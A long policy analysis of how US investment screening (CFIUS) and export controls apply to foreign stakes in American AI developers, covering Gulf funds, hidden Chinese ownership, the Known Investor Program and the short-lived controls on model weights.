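The law already lets CFIUS waive one requirement for state investors, the compulsory filing that applies to a foreign government's substantial interest. The investor must show that no government directs its investments and that it has a history of cooperating with the committee. CFIUS granted no such waivers in 2025.

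Friendly countries without "excepted" status have more to gain from faster clearance than the closest allies. Investors from excepted countries already get some relief under the current rules, as Mondaq's *CFIUS Takes Steps to Implement a Known Investor Program* notes in the case of Canada. Japanese investors, who lack that status, filed 62 notices between 2023 and 2025, about as many as Emirati investors did. The proposed criteria do not name favoured countries, according to the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch, so an Emirati fund would face the same tests as a Japanese one.

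For AI developers, the program would speed up less investment than its supporters suggest. A Gulf fund that buys a passive stake faces no review, so a developer's need for money is not enough to justify faster reviews. Supporters also have to show that investors will refuse to invest without extra rights, such as an observer seat. Some probably would refuse, because a fund that commits several billion dollars has ordinary commercial reasons to want a seat in the boardroom. But Anthropic's non-voting shares suggest that at least some investors accept much less.

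### What Gulf investors file

Emirati investors are among the most frequent filers with CFIUS, while investors from the other Gulf states file much less often. CFIUS's figures include deals that parties withdrew and refiled, so they overstate the number of separate deals.

| Investor's home country | Notices, 2025 | Notices, 2023–25 | Declarations, 2025 | Declarations, 2023–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
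| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 61 | 6 | 15 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Kuwait | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Qatar | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |

The 42 Emirati notices in finance, information and services are a poor measure of AI investment, because the category includes insurance, real estate and restaurants as well as software publishing and scientific research. Filings that concern companies dealing in critical technologies are more useful. Eight Emirati filings in 2025, a third of that year's total, were of this kind, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar had one each. Even these companies could all be chip designers or aerospace suppliers rather than AI developers.

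Filing counts are also a poor measure of the sums involved. Saudi investors made only seven filings in 2025, but CFIUS identified ten mergers and acquisitions of American companies involving them that year. The few with published prices totaled about $58.5 billion.

The requirement of three separate deals in three years is easier for Abu Dhabi's investors to meet than for Qatar's. All Qatari investors together made seven filings between 2023 and 2025, some of which may concern the same deal. Unless it filed more in 2026, a Qatari fund could own a valuable stake in an AI developer and still have filed on too few deals to join the program.

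### Gulf stakes in AI developers

MGX is the most active Gulf investor in American AI developers. The dates in this table come mostly from Ya Libnan. Varghese reported the purchase in Anthropic's public offering. Zawya's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* covers Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority.

| Investor | Developer | Date | Investment |
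| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MGX | xAI | January 2026 | Joined a $20 billion round |
| MGX | Anthropic | February 2026 | Co-led a $30 billion round |
| MGX | OpenAI | March 2026 | Co-led a $122 billion round |
| MGX | Anthropic | May 2026 | Joined a $65 billion round |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | May 2026 | Joined the same $65 billion round |
| MGX | Anthropic | November 2026 | Bought more shares in the public offering |

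Several of these investments added to older holdings. MGX owned part of Anthropic before February, and the OpenAI round was its fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI. It also invested in SpaceX after SpaceX had merged with xAI and gone public.

The amounts are for whole funding rounds with many investors, so MGX's share may be a small fraction of each. The one public clue to the size of a stake comes from an MGX spokesperson, who told Bloomberg News that the firm's holding in Anthropic had an unrealized gain of about $20 billion at the closing price on November 19. The holding must have been worth more than that, since the gain excludes what MGX paid.

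MGX's rights as an investor are harder to establish than the amounts it invested. Varghese describes its investments without mentioning a board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information at any of the three developers. The November purchase by itself looks like an investment any member of the public could make. But private funding rounds often come with separate agreements between the company and its larger investors. Without seeing those agreements, an outsider can't tell whether MGX's earlier stakes were passive or were covered investments that CFIUS could review. Technical access would be unusually sensitive because MGX owns parts of three direct competitors.

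### Close ties to China

Critics object that the Gulf states have close ties to China as well as to the United States. Gulf governments have long sold China much of their oil, and some of their state funds invest there. A fund that learned how an American developer trains its models could pass that knowledge on to a Chinese partner, perhaps without the developer finding out.

Supporters of the fast track answer that the distance condition was written for this problem. A fund that wants quicker treatment has to reveal its Chinese partners and plans, which gives it a reason to drop any that would worry CFIUS. Supporters can add that the US government already trusts the United Arab Emirates with sensitive goods. In July 2026 the Commerce Department relaxed its export controls on the country, citing its status as a Major Defense Partner (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce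 Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that officials also gave weight to the country's commitment to protecting sensitive technology through its own export controls.

That decision could also affect investment review. If some exports to Emirati investors no longer need a licence under the new rule, fewer of their deals will meet the export-licence test for compulsory filing.

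The July rule also shows why critics may not trust officials to judge an investor's distance from China. The Commerce Department promised to "favorably review" licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX had earlier used a digital currency from a company linked to Trump's family to make a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Senator Elizabeth Warren condemned the decision and called for the Commerce Secretary to testify about possible security risks. None of this proves that MGX is close to China or that officials did it a favour. The promise is also limited, because the department did not put MGX on its list of approved entities, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*.

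Trump's memorandum required fast-track investors to avoid partnering with adversaries, but the Treasury's proposed criteria are weaker. They deal mostly with who owns and runs the investor, and set no limit on what the investor owns in China. A Gulf fund with large Chinese holdings would have to disclose them in the questionnaire, but they would not automatically disqualify it. The applicant also chooses which related companies to include, so a state might put forward one of its funds and leave out a sister company with closer Chinese ties.

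Outside investors in these funds create another difficulty. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi turned to outside investors for the first time to raise MGX's AI fund. Under the proposed criteria, a Chinese state body could own up to 10% of a fund like this, with no right to appoint a director, and the fund could still join the program. If the fund answered truthfully, CFIUS would at least know about the stake and could consider it when reviewing a deal.

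CFIUS can therefore use the program to learn a lot about an investor that joins and later files a deal. But joining is voluntary, and a fund that buys only passive stakes has little reason to join because it doesn't need clearance. Such a fund could own billions of dollars' worth of shares in an AI developer and have extensive interests in China without having to show that it keeps the two separate.

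Some critics of Gulf investment are more concerned about the Gulf governments themselves. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic argued that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Biddle, who described Abu Dhabi as a repressive monarchy, objected that the paper left out the emirate's stake in the company. Cutting every tie to China would not answer this objection, because neither the United Arab Emirates nor any other Gulf monarchy is on the list of adversaries from which investors must keep their distance.

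## The view that review must reach further

The Known Investor Program vets only investors who volunteer, which funds with something to hide won't do. Swift and Soh (2026) raised this objection with the Treasury in March 2026 in *Strengthening Transparency, Eligibility, and Jurisdictional Scope in Foreign Investment Reviews*, on behalf of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on China. They support faster clearance for allies but think slow approvals are a minor problem compared with the difficulty of finding out who owns an investor.

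Critics who want review to reach further complain that foreign owners can hide behind American companies, that the program's eligibility rules don't cover go-betweens in countries that are not on the adversary list, and that CFIUS mostly has no power over businesses that foreigners start in the United States rather than buy.

### Hidden owners

A foreign government can set up a company in Delaware within minutes without disclosing who owns it. Americans and foreigners together form more than 2 million corporations and limited liability companies in the United States each year, which Swift and Soh call "far too many for CFIUS to track". Congress tried to solve this with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their real owners to the government. According to Swift and Soh, the Treasury's financial-crimes bureau has exempted more than 99% of the companies Congress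 meant to cover. They want the Treasury to reverse the exemptions so that CFIUS can look up who is behind a buyer.

Under US screening law, a company that a foreign government controls is a foreign investor even if it is registered in Delaware, so advocates of wider review go too far when they say that an American shell company lets an adversary bypass CFIUS entirely. But the shell does make the investor harder to identify, which matters a lot because most filings are voluntary. If a business believes its new shareholder is American, it has no reason to file, and CFIUS has no obvious reason to investigate the deal.

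One of Swift and Soh's examples is Wright USA, which insured officials of the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. The Chinese conglomerate Fosun bought it in 2015 and so, they say, gained access to personal information on tens of thousands of intelligence officials, some of them undercover. CFIUS looked at the deal only after it closed. Swift and Soh blame a web of shell companies, but a register of owners would help only if officials checked it, and they say that US officials vetted the insurer's underwriters and never investigated its owners.

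### Canyon Bridge and Lattice Semiconductor

Their stronger example is a 2016 bid for Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon chip maker that supplied the US government. That November, Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a new buyout fund registered in Delaware, with an office in Menlo Park, California, agreed to buy Lattice for $1.3 billion. Later that month, Reuters used Chinese corporate filings to trace part of the money to China's central government (*Chinese Government Money Helped Canyon Bridge Acquire U.S. Chip Maker*, 2016).

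The White House (2017) later published the chain of companies behind the bid:

| Company | Registered in | Role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China Venture Capital Fund Corporation | China | Parent of Yitai, with Chinese state-owned entities as its owners |
| Yitai Capital | Hong Kong | Limited partner in the fund |
| Canyon Bridge Fund I | Delaware | The fund |
| Canyon Bridge Capital Investment | Cayman Islands | Holding company |
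| Canyon Bridge Acquisition Company | Delaware | Holding company |
| Canyon Bridge Merger Sub | Delaware | Company set up for the merger |

Swift and Soh say that all of the fund's money came from the State Council, China's top government body. Reuters reported only that the central government had supplied part of it, though the White House listed no investors other than Yitai and its parent.

Canyon Bridge first planned to rely on its American registration instead of filing with CFIUS, according to Swift and Soh, but Lattice and the lawyers persuaded it to file. The parties filed in January 2017 and again in March, and in June Baker and Roumeliotis reported for Reuters that a third filing was coming. Each filing allowed up to 75 more days of review under the rules at the time. CFIUS and the parties could not agree on conditions, according to Lattice Semiconductor (2017), so the committee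 referred the deal to President Trump, who blocked it on September 13.

The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on President Donald J. Trump's Decision* (2017) cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role in the Lattice deal, the security of the chip supply, and the U.S. government's use of Lattice products. Trump's order covered any substantially equivalent deal that the same owners might attempt through other companies.

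People who think existing law is enough can fairly cite this case too. CFIUS had jurisdiction despite the Delaware registrations, and the President stopped the deal before it closed. But CFIUS received a filing because Lattice chose to make one, and reporters could examine the buyer because the takeover of a listed company is public. A fund that buys a small stake in a private company may face neither a filing nor press scrutiny.

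### The same structure in an AI funding round

Suppose a Chinese state body puts $500 million into a Californian fund registered in Delaware, through companies in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands. The fund's two American managers use the money to buy about 0.05% of an AI developer worth $965 billion. The developer sees a Californian fund among its many investors, and it may never learn where the money came from unless it demands to know who the limited partners are.

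Whether CFIUS could review the stake depends on how independent the fund's managers are. If they make every decision themselves and pass on no technical information, the rule on investment funds leaves the state body's stake outside review, even if CFIUS knows who all the fund's owners are. The remedy that Swift and Soh propose for hidden ownership would therefore not bring such a passive stake under review. Congress or the Treasury would have to change the rules on passive investors.

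If the state body secretly directs the managers, the fund itself is a foreign investor. An observer seat at the developer could then bring the stake under review, provided the developer is a TID US business. Disclosure could help a lot, because an investigator who saw a Chinese state body behind the fund would know to ask who directs the managers. The register alone might not show this, since a list of owners doesn't include private understandings between an investor and a manager.

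Buying second-hand shares can lengthen the chain between investor and developer. In May 2026, six months before Anthropic listed, Fortune (2026) described investors scrambling for its shares, which they had few regular ways to buy. Vested Finance, which markets stakes in private companies, tells prospective buyers of Anthropic shares that they would typically become limited partners in a Delaware vehicle that holds the shares indirectly. Such vehicles are ordinary and lawful, and they let people invest far less than the $50 million or more that a direct purchase can require. But they separate the investor from the developer as much as Canyon Bridge's fund did, without anyone having to announce a takeover bid.

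### Chinese holdings in American AI developers

The clearest evidence of Chinese money concerns SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. In June, ProPublica published details from records it had gone to court to unseal. At least a dozen investors with addresses in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia had bought into SpaceX between 2018 and 2021 through an American firm, Tomales Bay Capital. They invested between $800,000 and $40 million each. One investor was a company owned by David Su, whose Beijing venture capital firm has also backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors. Some of the others are shell companies with hidden owners, including a Delaware company that invested about $10 million.

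SpaceX apparently knew about money of this kind. Iqbaljit Kahlon, who runs Tomales Bay, testified that SpaceX preferred to avoid Chinese investors but found them acceptable if they invested through offshore vehicles, ProPublica reported in March 2025. That October, ProPublica reported further testimony that some Chinese investors had bought SpaceX shares directly. SpaceX did, however, cancel a $50 million investment by China's LEO Group in 2021 after the deal became public.

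None of this shows that the Chinese state owns part of SpaceX. The investors ProPublica found in China or Russia seem to be wealthy businesspeople or their children. A lawyer for Tomales Bay said that few if any of the investors on the list were citizens of an adversary country, and that all were passive limited partners who received only financial figures. Su's firm said he was a Singapore citizen and had received no private information about SpaceX.

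But according to the minutes of a 2021 meeting, Kahlon promised a potential investor in China quarterly business updates, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its chief financial officer. If the investors got only valuations, CFIUS had nothing to review. A visit that revealed how SpaceX builds its rockets could give CFIUS grounds for review, because rocket technology is on the US control lists.

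Anyone on that list who still held a stake in February 2026 came to own a small part of xAI without making a new investment. Warren and Kim (2026), two Democratic senators, pointed out to the Pentagon that month that there was no public information on what percentage of SpaceX belonged to Chinese investors. They also asked whether defence officials had worked with CFIUS to establish if it could review the stakes.

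There is no confirmed Chinese holding in OpenAI or Anthropic, direct or through a fund, and both companies have kept known Chinese investors out of share sales. OpenAI barred them from earlier private rounds, according to unnamed sources in NTD's *Security Fears Reshape Capital Flows as SpaceX Sidelines Chinese Investments*. Kommersant's *Anthropic закрыла IPO для инвесторов из Китая* (2026) reports that Anthropic excluded institutions in mainland China and Hong Kong from its November 2026 public offering, and that several banks turned away their orders, citing US arms-export rules.

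These bans work only against investors who are visibly Chinese. The SpaceX list became public through a business dispute in a Delaware court, and no similar case has revealed the investors behind the funds that hold OpenAI or Anthropic shares. The lack of a known Chinese stake in either company is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

### What Chinese investors file

Chinese investors filed 33 notices with CFIUS in 2025, the most of any country, but only eight of their filings concerned companies dealing in critical technologies. The committee counts Hong Kong as part of China.

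| Investor's home country | Notices, 2025 | Declarations, 2025 | Filings involving critical technology, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 33 | 5 | 8 |
| Japan | 23 | 18 | 20 |
| United Arab Emirates | 18 | 6 | 8 |
| Canada | 15 | 9 | 8 |
| France | 10 | 14 | 16 |

The 33 notices greatly overstate the number of Chinese deals, because each refiling counts as a new notice. The Lattice bid alone would have produced three. According to CFIUS, investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most notices in 2025 when each deal is counted once. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices, so the 33 Chinese notices came from at most 15 deals. China's lead therefore mainly reflects how often its investors had to refile. Many of them probably needed more time because CFIUS had found a security risk, the usual reason for withdrawing a notice that year.

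The critical-technology figure also includes refilings. Critical-technology filings make up about a fifth of Chinese filings, compared with nearly half of Japanese ones. Chinese investors may be avoiding the most sensitive American companies because they expect a refusal, in which case the current rules already deter them. Some may instead invest through structures that look American or Singaporean, as Swift and Soh fear. Either would keep the number of filings low. It is also possible that none of the eight filings involved an AI developer.

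### Go-betweens in third countries

The proposed criteria for the Known Investor Program exclude investors with certain close ties to six adversary countries. Swift and Soh would add the countries that the Commerce Department classes as non-market economies, a label used in anti-dumping cases for countries where the state heavily shapes prices and investment. They also want CFIUS to consider which countries help adversaries evade sanctions or obtain controlled technology. Their examples include Myanmar's purchases of Iranian diesel, South Africa's ties to the Iranian and Russian militaries, and intermediaries in Turkey and Singapore that arrange China's purchases of sanctioned oil.

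This is the weakest of their three arguments. An oil trader's conduct is weak evidence about a state fund in the same country. If CFIUS disqualified all of Singapore's investors, it would exclude GIC, which co-led a funding round in Anthropic, because of the conduct of unrelated companies. The exclusion would also achieve less than it seems to, because an investor outside the program can still buy the same stake.

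For AI developers, the most important go-between is probably a Gulf fund with Chinese partners, but Swift and Soh name no Gulf state. Limiting what a fund may own in China, or its joint ventures there, would address that risk more directly than a longer list of countries.

### Businesses that foreigners start themselves

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in existing American businesses. If a foreign company founds a new one, which lawyers call a greenfield investment, the committee generally has no say unless its separate rules on real estate apply. Swift and Soh argue that the danger can be the same as in a purchase. President Trump promised in his 2025 memorandum to seek more power over such investments, and they want Congress to grant it for three kinds of case:

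- investments near sensitive government or military sites;
- investments in sectors where CFIUS filing is already compulsory;
- investments by people or companies connected to adversary countries or non-market economies.

Supporters of wider review worry, for example, that a Chinese company could open an AI laboratory in California and hire engineers away from American developers. The company could learn a lot about how its rivals train their models, though it wouldn't obtain their model weights this way. CFIUS could not review the laboratory because the company would not have bought an existing business. The engineers' former employers could sue over stolen trade secrets, but theft is hard to prove when an engineer has only memorized them.

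Only the last of the three categories would reliably cover such a laboratory. The compulsory-filing category depends largely on critical technologies, and an AI model may not count as one. If a Gulf government founded a similar laboratory far from any military base, the laboratory might fall outside all three.

Swift and Soh cite the UK's National Security and Investment Act as a precedent. But they acknowledge that the Act's power applies when someone gains control of an existing asset, so it would not necessarily cover a laboratory that starts with only money and new staff.

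### The search for unfiled deals

CFIUS has staff who look for non-notified transactions, which are deals that nobody filed for review. They use tips, press reports, commercial databases, classified intelligence, and referrals from Congress and other agencies. They identified thousands of potential cases in 2025, but only a small fraction went further, according to the law firm Wiley's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026).

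| Step | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deals investigated | 98 | 90 |
| Official inquiries opened | 76 | 62 |
| Filings requested | 12 | 9 |

In two more cases in 2025, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally asked.

Officials may have dropped most of these deals because they were plainly harmless or outside CFIUS's jurisdiction, so the numbers don't show that the committee let thousands of risky deals through. CFIUS does not publish its reasons, or say how many more deals it would have pursued with a larger staff. The decline since 2024 is just as hard to interpret. There may have been fewer suspicious deals, or the lapses in government funding may have left officials less time to look for them.

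More seriously, the count includes only deals that CFIUS noticed. If a state fund hides its stake well enough, the deal looks domestic and isn't counted. CFIUS has published no estimate of how much it misses, but it could make one by picking past investments in AI developers at random and tracing every owner, assuming it could compel the funds to answer. If it traced 100 and found no hidden state money, the true share of investments containing it would probably be below 3%.

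CFIUS can still act when it finds a deal late. Wiley notes that in 2025 the President ordered Suirui International to give up Jupiter Systems, which it had already bought. But forcing an investor to sell can't undo what it has learned.

### More cases for a small staff

The obvious objection to wider jurisdiction is that it could overwhelm CFIUS with harmless deals. CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, when its member agencies faced what it calls "considerable staffing shortages". If one in every thousand of the 2 million companies formed each year had a foreign founder and a sensitive line of business, reviewing new businesses would add 2,000 cases a year, nearly six times the current load. Most would be harmless, as most deals already are, and clearing them would leave officials less time to trace hidden owners.

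Swift and Soh anticipate this, so they would limit the new power to their three categories. They also argue that ownership disclosure would save CFIUS work, because investigators could quickly see whether a buyer was really American. That seems right, and it makes disclosure their most attractive proposal. It would create no new category of case, and most of the paperwork would fall on companies that already know who owns them.

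For companies in general, reviewing every passive foreign stake would be much harder to justify. A narrower rule could require only the largest AI developers to find out who ultimately owns the funds that invest in them and report this to CFIUS. There are few such developers, so the committee could probably handle the reports. The rule would work best while a developer is still private and can choose its shareholders, because a listed company has little control over who buys its shares.

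## The view that export controls protect weights better than ownership review

Even if CFIUS could trace every owner of an AI developer, it could not stop someone who owns no shares from stealing the developer's model weights. A hacker in another country can copy them, an employee can take them to a new job, and the developer itself can license them to a foreign partner. Supporters of export controls therefore want the law to regulate transfers of the weights and focus less on who owns the developer.

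Export controls require a government licence to send certain items abroad. The US Commerce Department runs them for most civilian technology. They can also apply inside the country, because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export".

This view is right about how weights are likely to leak, but less convincing about the remedy. The Commerce Department has twice tried to control AI models through export rules, abandoning one attempt two days before companies had to comply and the other after 18 days. American investment law also takes its list of critical technologies from export law, so choosing between the two is harder than it sounds.

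### Leaks that need no shares

CFIUS's own annual report supports the argument about theft. In it, CFIUS describes foreign intelligence services, and hackers working for them, as the most persistent cyber threat to American trade secrets, and says that hackers regularly target companies, universities and federal research institutions. When its member agencies studied how foreigners obtain critical technology through business deals, they looked only at mergers and acquisitions. They left out licensing, contracts and similar arrangements, so the report does not show how much technology leaves by those routes.

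A rival can also gain a lot without the weights, by putting many questions to an American model and training its own model on the answers. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data. The committee wants tougher measures against Chinese AI, so it isn't neutral, but none of what it describes requires buying shares.

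CFIUS can't review a foreign supplier that has no equity in a developer, but the supplier would still need an export licence to receive controlled weights. Commerce can also tighten a control as models improve, whereas a CFIUS clearance generally stands.

| How a foreign government might gain | Ownership review | Export controls on weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its hackers copy the weights | No deal to review | Make the transfer illegal but don't prevent it |
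| An employee takes the weights abroad | No deal to review | Make the transfer illegal, and can limit which staff have access |
| The developer licenses the weights to a foreign company | Applies only if the company also buys equity | Require a licence |
| A rival trains on the model's answers | No deal to review | Have no effect unless using the model counts as an export |
| An investor presses for an early release | Can apply if the investor has a board seat or similar rights | Have no effect |

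Other governments also use export law for AI. China's Commerce Ministry is adding 40 products, including some in AI, to a list of products whose exporters must register first, according to Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies*.

### How export law decides what CFIUS can review

Officials based the CFIUS definition of critical technologies on export control lists because they judged these to be the most reliable way to identify sensitive technology. Two of its categories could cover an AI model:

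- items on the Commerce Control List, the department's main list, that it controls for certain reasons, including "regional stability";
- emerging and foundational technologies that it controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

If Commerce controls a developer's weights in either of these ways, the developer becomes a TID US business, whatever personal data it holds, and CFIUS gains power over foreign stakes in it. CFIUS can then review even a small stake if it gives the investor a say in when to release the model. Filing can become compulsory if sending the weights to the investor would need a licence.

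Listing weights for export control would also let CFIUS protect training methods, an effect that is less obvious and may matter most. The export control may cover only the weights themselves. But once the weights are a critical technology, the methods that produced them count as technical information under the CFIUS rules, and a foreign investment that comes with a right to learn about those methods is a covered investment.

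Officials may also find it hard to tell which companies make a critical technology. Companies whose products are on the Commerce Control List don't have to register with the Commerce Department. To identify them for the CFIUS report, the department examined the deals that parties had filed and its own records of licence applications and product classification requests. A developer that keeps its weights in the United States has little reason to apply for a licence, so it could easily be missing from those records.

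### Control entry 4E091

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce added model weights to the Commerce Control List as entry 4E091. The entry was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set worldwide controls on advanced chips. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) explains that the entry covered models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. The count included later training such as fine-tuning.

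The entry left out published weights. It also left out closed models less capable than the best published one, presumably because a foreign government could download something better.

Exporting any other weights above the threshold required a licence, whatever the destination. An exception covered companies based in the United States and 18 allied places, such as Japan, France and the United Kingdom, if they met security conditions. Officials would normally refuse a licence for exports to anyone else. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates were not among the 18, so the state funds from those countries that have invested in Anthropic would have had little chance of receiving its weights if the entry covered those weights.

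The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and a senior Commerce official told enforcement staff not to apply it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) noted that officials had not said whether they would abandon the control on model weights or bring it back in another form.

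A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 formally removed 4E091, the export control on model weights, along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. Commerce stated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule.

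4E091 stayed on the control list for 22 months, although nobody enforced it. The text of the rule in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) shows that Commerce based the licence requirement on regional stability. This matters for investment review because regional stability is one of the reasons for control named in the CFIUS definition of critical technology. Read literally, the definition made any weights that 4E091 covered a critical technology.

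Suppose a Qatari fund bought a small stake with an observer seat in a developer whose best model fell under 4E091. The duty to file would have depended on the date:

| Date of the deal | Status of 4E091 | Would it have made filing compulsory? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before January 13, 2025 | Did not exist | No |
| January 13 to May 14, 2025 | On the list, but exporters did not yet have to comply | Doubtful |
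| May 15, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | On the list, but officials had orders not to enforce it | Yes, on a literal reading |
| From November 19, 2026 | Removed | No |

Lawyers could dispute the third row by arguing that an item isn't "controlled" if the government has publicly promised to ignore the control. The literal reading seems stronger to me, because an instruction to enforcement staff doesn't repeal a regulation, and Commerce evidently thought it needed a new rule to do that.

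MGX, the Qatar Investment Authority and GIC joined funding rounds for American AI developers during that period, between January and May 2026. If any of them received an observer seat or technical access, and the developer had a model that 4E091 covered, the parties may have had to file with CFIUS. There is no public evidence that the funds received such rights, and CFIUS's confidentiality rules would probably hide any filing. The current administration is unlikely to punish investors for ignoring an entry that it told its staff to ignore. A later administration could be less forgiving, and CFIUS can review an unfiled deal years after it closes.

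For deals made now, the removal of 4E091 has narrowed CFIUS's power as well as Commerce's. President Trump promised that CFIUS would address a wider range of technologies. The November rule does not fulfil that promise for weights, although a future control still could.

### Frontier models below the threshold

Even with strict enforcement, 4E091 would have missed many of the models it was meant to protect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models have typically been too high.

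*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after a model's initial training. Anthropic was therefore using roughly the same counting method as the export rule. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov noted in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos, could still have used more than 10^26.

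A single model above the threshold would have made Anthropic a TID US business. But the company's other models would not have been critical technologies, so a briefing on methods used only for those models would not by itself have made a foreign shareholder's investment a covered investment.

A fixed limit on training computation covers fewer models of a given ability over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If better methods cut the amount needed by two thirds each year, a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations one year would take about 0.7 × 10^26 the next, and would fall below a threshold of 10^26. The Commerce Department could instead base a control on what models can do, but it would need agreed tests, and developers would have to run them before they knew whether they needed a licence.

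### The June 2026 letter

Commerce's other attempt was an is-informed letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a named export. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. It covered the company's Fable and Mythos models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could receive the models.

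Officials were worried about cyber attacks. Anthropic's Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards, while Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed and was available to a smaller group of users. Another American company had reportedly told the government that researchers could get around Fable's safeguards and use the model to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and complained that it had not received detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

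Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. On June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos. Commerce withdrew the whole directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

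Supporters of export controls see the case as evidence of how quickly the government can act. Commerce cut off foreign access to two models within a day, whereas a full CFIUS review and investigation can take three months. But Commerce's letter also cut off American customers, and it affected Anthropic's foreign shareholders only as users of the models, so a state fund with a stake in the company kept its shares and whatever rights came with them.

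### Whether the letter made the models critical technologies

According to Mayer Brown, Commerce gave two legal grounds for the letter, and they have different consequences for CFIUS.

One such power was section 1758, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The CFIUS definition covers emerging and foundational technologies "controlled under section 1758" and doesn't expressly require them to be on the Commerce Control List as well. If Commerce used this power validly, Fable and Mythos were probably critical technologies for 18 days, regardless of how many operations Anthropic used to train them.

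The other ground was a rule that lets Commerce require a licence for any item under its jurisdiction that might reach military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The rule concerns who might use an item, so a laptop could need a licence if Chinese military intelligence were the buyer, but that wouldn't make laptops a critical technology. If only this ground were valid, the letter would have restricted Anthropic's exports without giving CFIUS any new power.

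The section 1758 ground is doubtful. Export law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item. It is also odd to treat two of one company's products as an emerging technology but not any equally capable model from a competitor.

Commerce also treated using a model over the internet as an export. It had taken the opposite position on remote access to software in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. A bill in Congress would give it the power to regulate such access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors think it lacks that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's authority. Commerce has since withdrawn the directive, so the court may never decide the question.

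A court could reject the claim about remote access and still accept that the weights were subject to export controls. The status of the weights matters more for investment review, because the filing test is whether the company would need a licence to export its technology to the investor.

The letter had almost no practical effect on investment in June 2026. It lasted only 18 days, and parties must make a compulsory filing at least 30 days before closing. It also did not turn stakes that foreigners already held into covered investments.

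If the literal reading is right, though, Commerce could use another letter to extend CFIUS's power over a chosen developer at short notice. Suppose a Gulf fund is about to take an observer seat at a laboratory that has no product and no users' data. Without a control on its models, the laboratory may not be a TID US business. A letter citing section 1758 could make it one before the deal closed. This would be useful in an emergency but unsettling for investors, who could not know in advance whether they would have to file.

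A published export control would be fairer than ownership review. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could set technical limits for all AI developers under 0Y521, a temporary category in its export control system. The legal basis Commerce chose would determine whether this also extended CFIUS's powers.

### Whether a licence rule stops theft

The risk of theft is the best reason to look beyond a developer's shareholders. Export controls can punish someone who sends weights abroad illegally, but a licence requirement doesn't stop hackers from copying the file. Preventing that requires protecting the computers that hold it.

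The AI Diffusion Rule included security standards for protecting model weights. Companies in allied countries that wanted to receive weights without a licence had to store them on devices that no other organization used, vet people with access to the data centre, and run a programme to detect insider threats. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a connection was fast enough to transfer the whole model out within six months, users could reach the weights only through a narrow and closely reviewed interface.

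This last standard is stricter than it may sound. Someone copying two terabytes of model weights at 127 kilobytes a second would have the whole file in six months, and an ordinary home internet connection is many times faster.

But these conditions did not apply to a developer that kept its weights in its own American data centres, because it was not exporting them. Even if fully enforced, they would have protected copies held by foreign companies while leaving the developer to decide how to secure its weights at home. Congress could apply the same standards directly to the largest American developers without using export law.

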